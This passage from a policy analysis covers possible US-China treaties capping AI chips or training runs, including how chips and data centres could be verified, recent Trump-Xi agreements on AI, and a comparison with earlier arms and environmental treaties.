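A ranking could be easier to accept if it were temporary. A chip treaty could adapt the Montreal Protocol's grace period by letting China's cap rise over ten years while the American cap stayed fixed. Goldstein and Salib object to a *permanent* second place, so such a schedule might answer them. American hawks would dislike it because it would end the American advantage, which is also why China might sign. Each increase would need to be automatic, or China would have to trust a future American government to allow it.

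The two countries could avoid the issue by limiting the size of training runs instead of the stock of chips. China would then have formal equality and the United States would keep its larger stock, though American companies would still give up more. This arrangement is probably the most likely of those here to satisfy both governments' pride, but verifying it is much harder than counting chips.

### Declaring, locating and inspecting chips

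To verify a chip cap, each government would first declare its data centres and the chips in them, and factories would report what they made and shipped. Inspectors could then compare the two sets of records. Very few factories make advanced AI chips, which makes verification easier, just as the small number of CFC plants helped the parties to the Montreal Protocol.

Chips can also help verify their own location. American Compass' *Protecting American AI Dominance from China’s Globalization Playbook* recommends that the US government require location checks for the chips and chip-making equipment it controls. One possible method is to time how long a chip takes to answer a coded signal from a computer at a known place. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds or less means the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. Signals from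 several places would narrow the area. Inspectors would need to visit chips that lack this feature or a connection.

A very large data centre is about as easy to find from outside as a shipyard or a missile silo. Satellite images show the silos that the treaty counts, but they don't show whether a data centre holds old chips, new ones or none. On site, inspectors could check serial numbers and count a sample of the racks.

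Small shipments of AI chips are much easier to hide than battleships were. Rhodium Group describes Megaspeed, a Singapore firm under investigation for supplying American AI compute to Chinese customers. The Commerce Department paused its inquiry and delayed trade restrictions on the firm for months, then imposed them on Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian entities on 23 November 2026. American Compass reports that documented smuggling profits far exceed the budget of the bureau that enforces the controls.

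Renting creates a problem that ships and silos never had. A company in one country can use chips in another, so a treaty would have to define whose chips they are. It could borrow from the Montreal Protocol's definition of consumption:

AI compute used = compute at home + compute rented abroad − compute rented to foreigners

A country with 100 units at home that rents 40 abroad and lets foreigners use 10 would count as using 130. A cap based only on location would miss the extra 30. But a customer's identity is easier to disguise than a chip's location, and cloud companies would have to show inspectors their client records.

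The acceptable margin of error depends on the type of limit. A secret cluster of 100,000 H100s would be less than 1 per cent of the world's stock at the start of 2026, so it would barely weaken a cap on the total stock, but it could exceed the training limit in the 2025 draft within three hours. Inspectors enforcing a training limit would therefore have to detect much smaller violations and learn what the chips were doing as well as where they were.

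One proposal for this, from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, is to place independent evaluators inside AI companies. Leicht explains that the evaluators would have access to internal models, logs and communications. Such access could reveal a forbidden training run, but also trade secrets and perhaps military work. The companies might accept evaluators from their own country, but Chinese evaluators in an American laboratory would raise the same fear that kept Soviet inspectors out of the most secret American missile factories.

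Singer calls the science of verification "nascent" and says it is not yet clear what is technically possible. With current methods, a rough cap on large stocks of chips looks feasible if both governments cooperate. A strict limit on training would need tools not yet proven in use between rivals.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The recent talks on AI grew out of a narrower promise. In November 2024, Xi and President Joe Biden agreed in Lima that a human must control any decision to use a nuclear weapon, according to China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026). After Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, People's Daily's *Making AI new frontier for China-U.S. cooperation* (2026) reported that the two leaders had agreed to hold talks on AI between their governments.

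At the September summit, the US and Chinese governments established a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round due in November, and agreed to create a communication channel for AI-related incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). The White House said both leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", though Xinhua kept the usual name. Stan (2026) notes in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the American fact sheet does not define an incident.

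The channel might still matter. According to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), Bessent said in November that it should let either country promptly warn the other of a serious incident. If the two governments used it to share evidence of dangerous behaviour, they might agree more about the threat. But they could also use it only for emergencies and otherwise learn little from each other.

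On 19 November in Shenzhen, Trump and Xi agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Bessent said this bars AI from launching major military operations by itself. The agreement goes beyond the 2024 promise about nuclear weapons, but neither government has explained how it will work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). At the same meeting, Xi called for cooperation on AI security, while Trump opposed global regulation of AI (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026).

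None of these agreements limits chips, data centres or training. They fit the forecast in *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal* (Campbell, 2026) that a sweeping deal to slow AI was unlikely but narrower cooperation on the worst risks was possible. The existing limits on chips are American export controls, which China never accepted. On 2 December, Rhodium Group thought Washington would most likely drift between looser and stricter versions of these controls. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

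### AI compute beside the earlier cases

| Case | Substitutes | Side payments | Shared threat | Ranking | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fur seals, 1911 | Hunting on land | Shares of skins and cash advances | Loss of the herds | Countries with herds kept most of their skins | Patrols, closed ports and marked skins |
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | Cruisers, submarines and refitted ships | Ban on new Pacific bases, which favoured Japan | Cost and danger of a naval race | 5:5:3, which Japan later rejected | No inspectors, but battleships were hard to hide |
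| SALT I, 1972 | More warheads on each missile | None between the parties | Nuclear war | More Soviet launchers, better American technology | Satellites |
| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | Other chemicals and products that did little or no harm to ozone | Multilateral Fund | Ozone loss, with stronger evidence soon after signing | Same cuts for all, but later for developing countries | National reports, supported by air measurements |
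| North Korea, 1994 | Uranium enrichment in place of plutonium | Fuel oil and two promised reactors | Felt mainly by the United States and its partners | Not a main issue | Inspectors at the frozen sites |
| AI compute, 2026 | Better software, which restores the danger along with the benefit | Chips, AI services or trade relief, all politically difficult | Loss of control over AI, which many leaders doubt | United States ahead by about 7 to 1 | Large sites are countable, but smuggled and rented chips are hard to trace |
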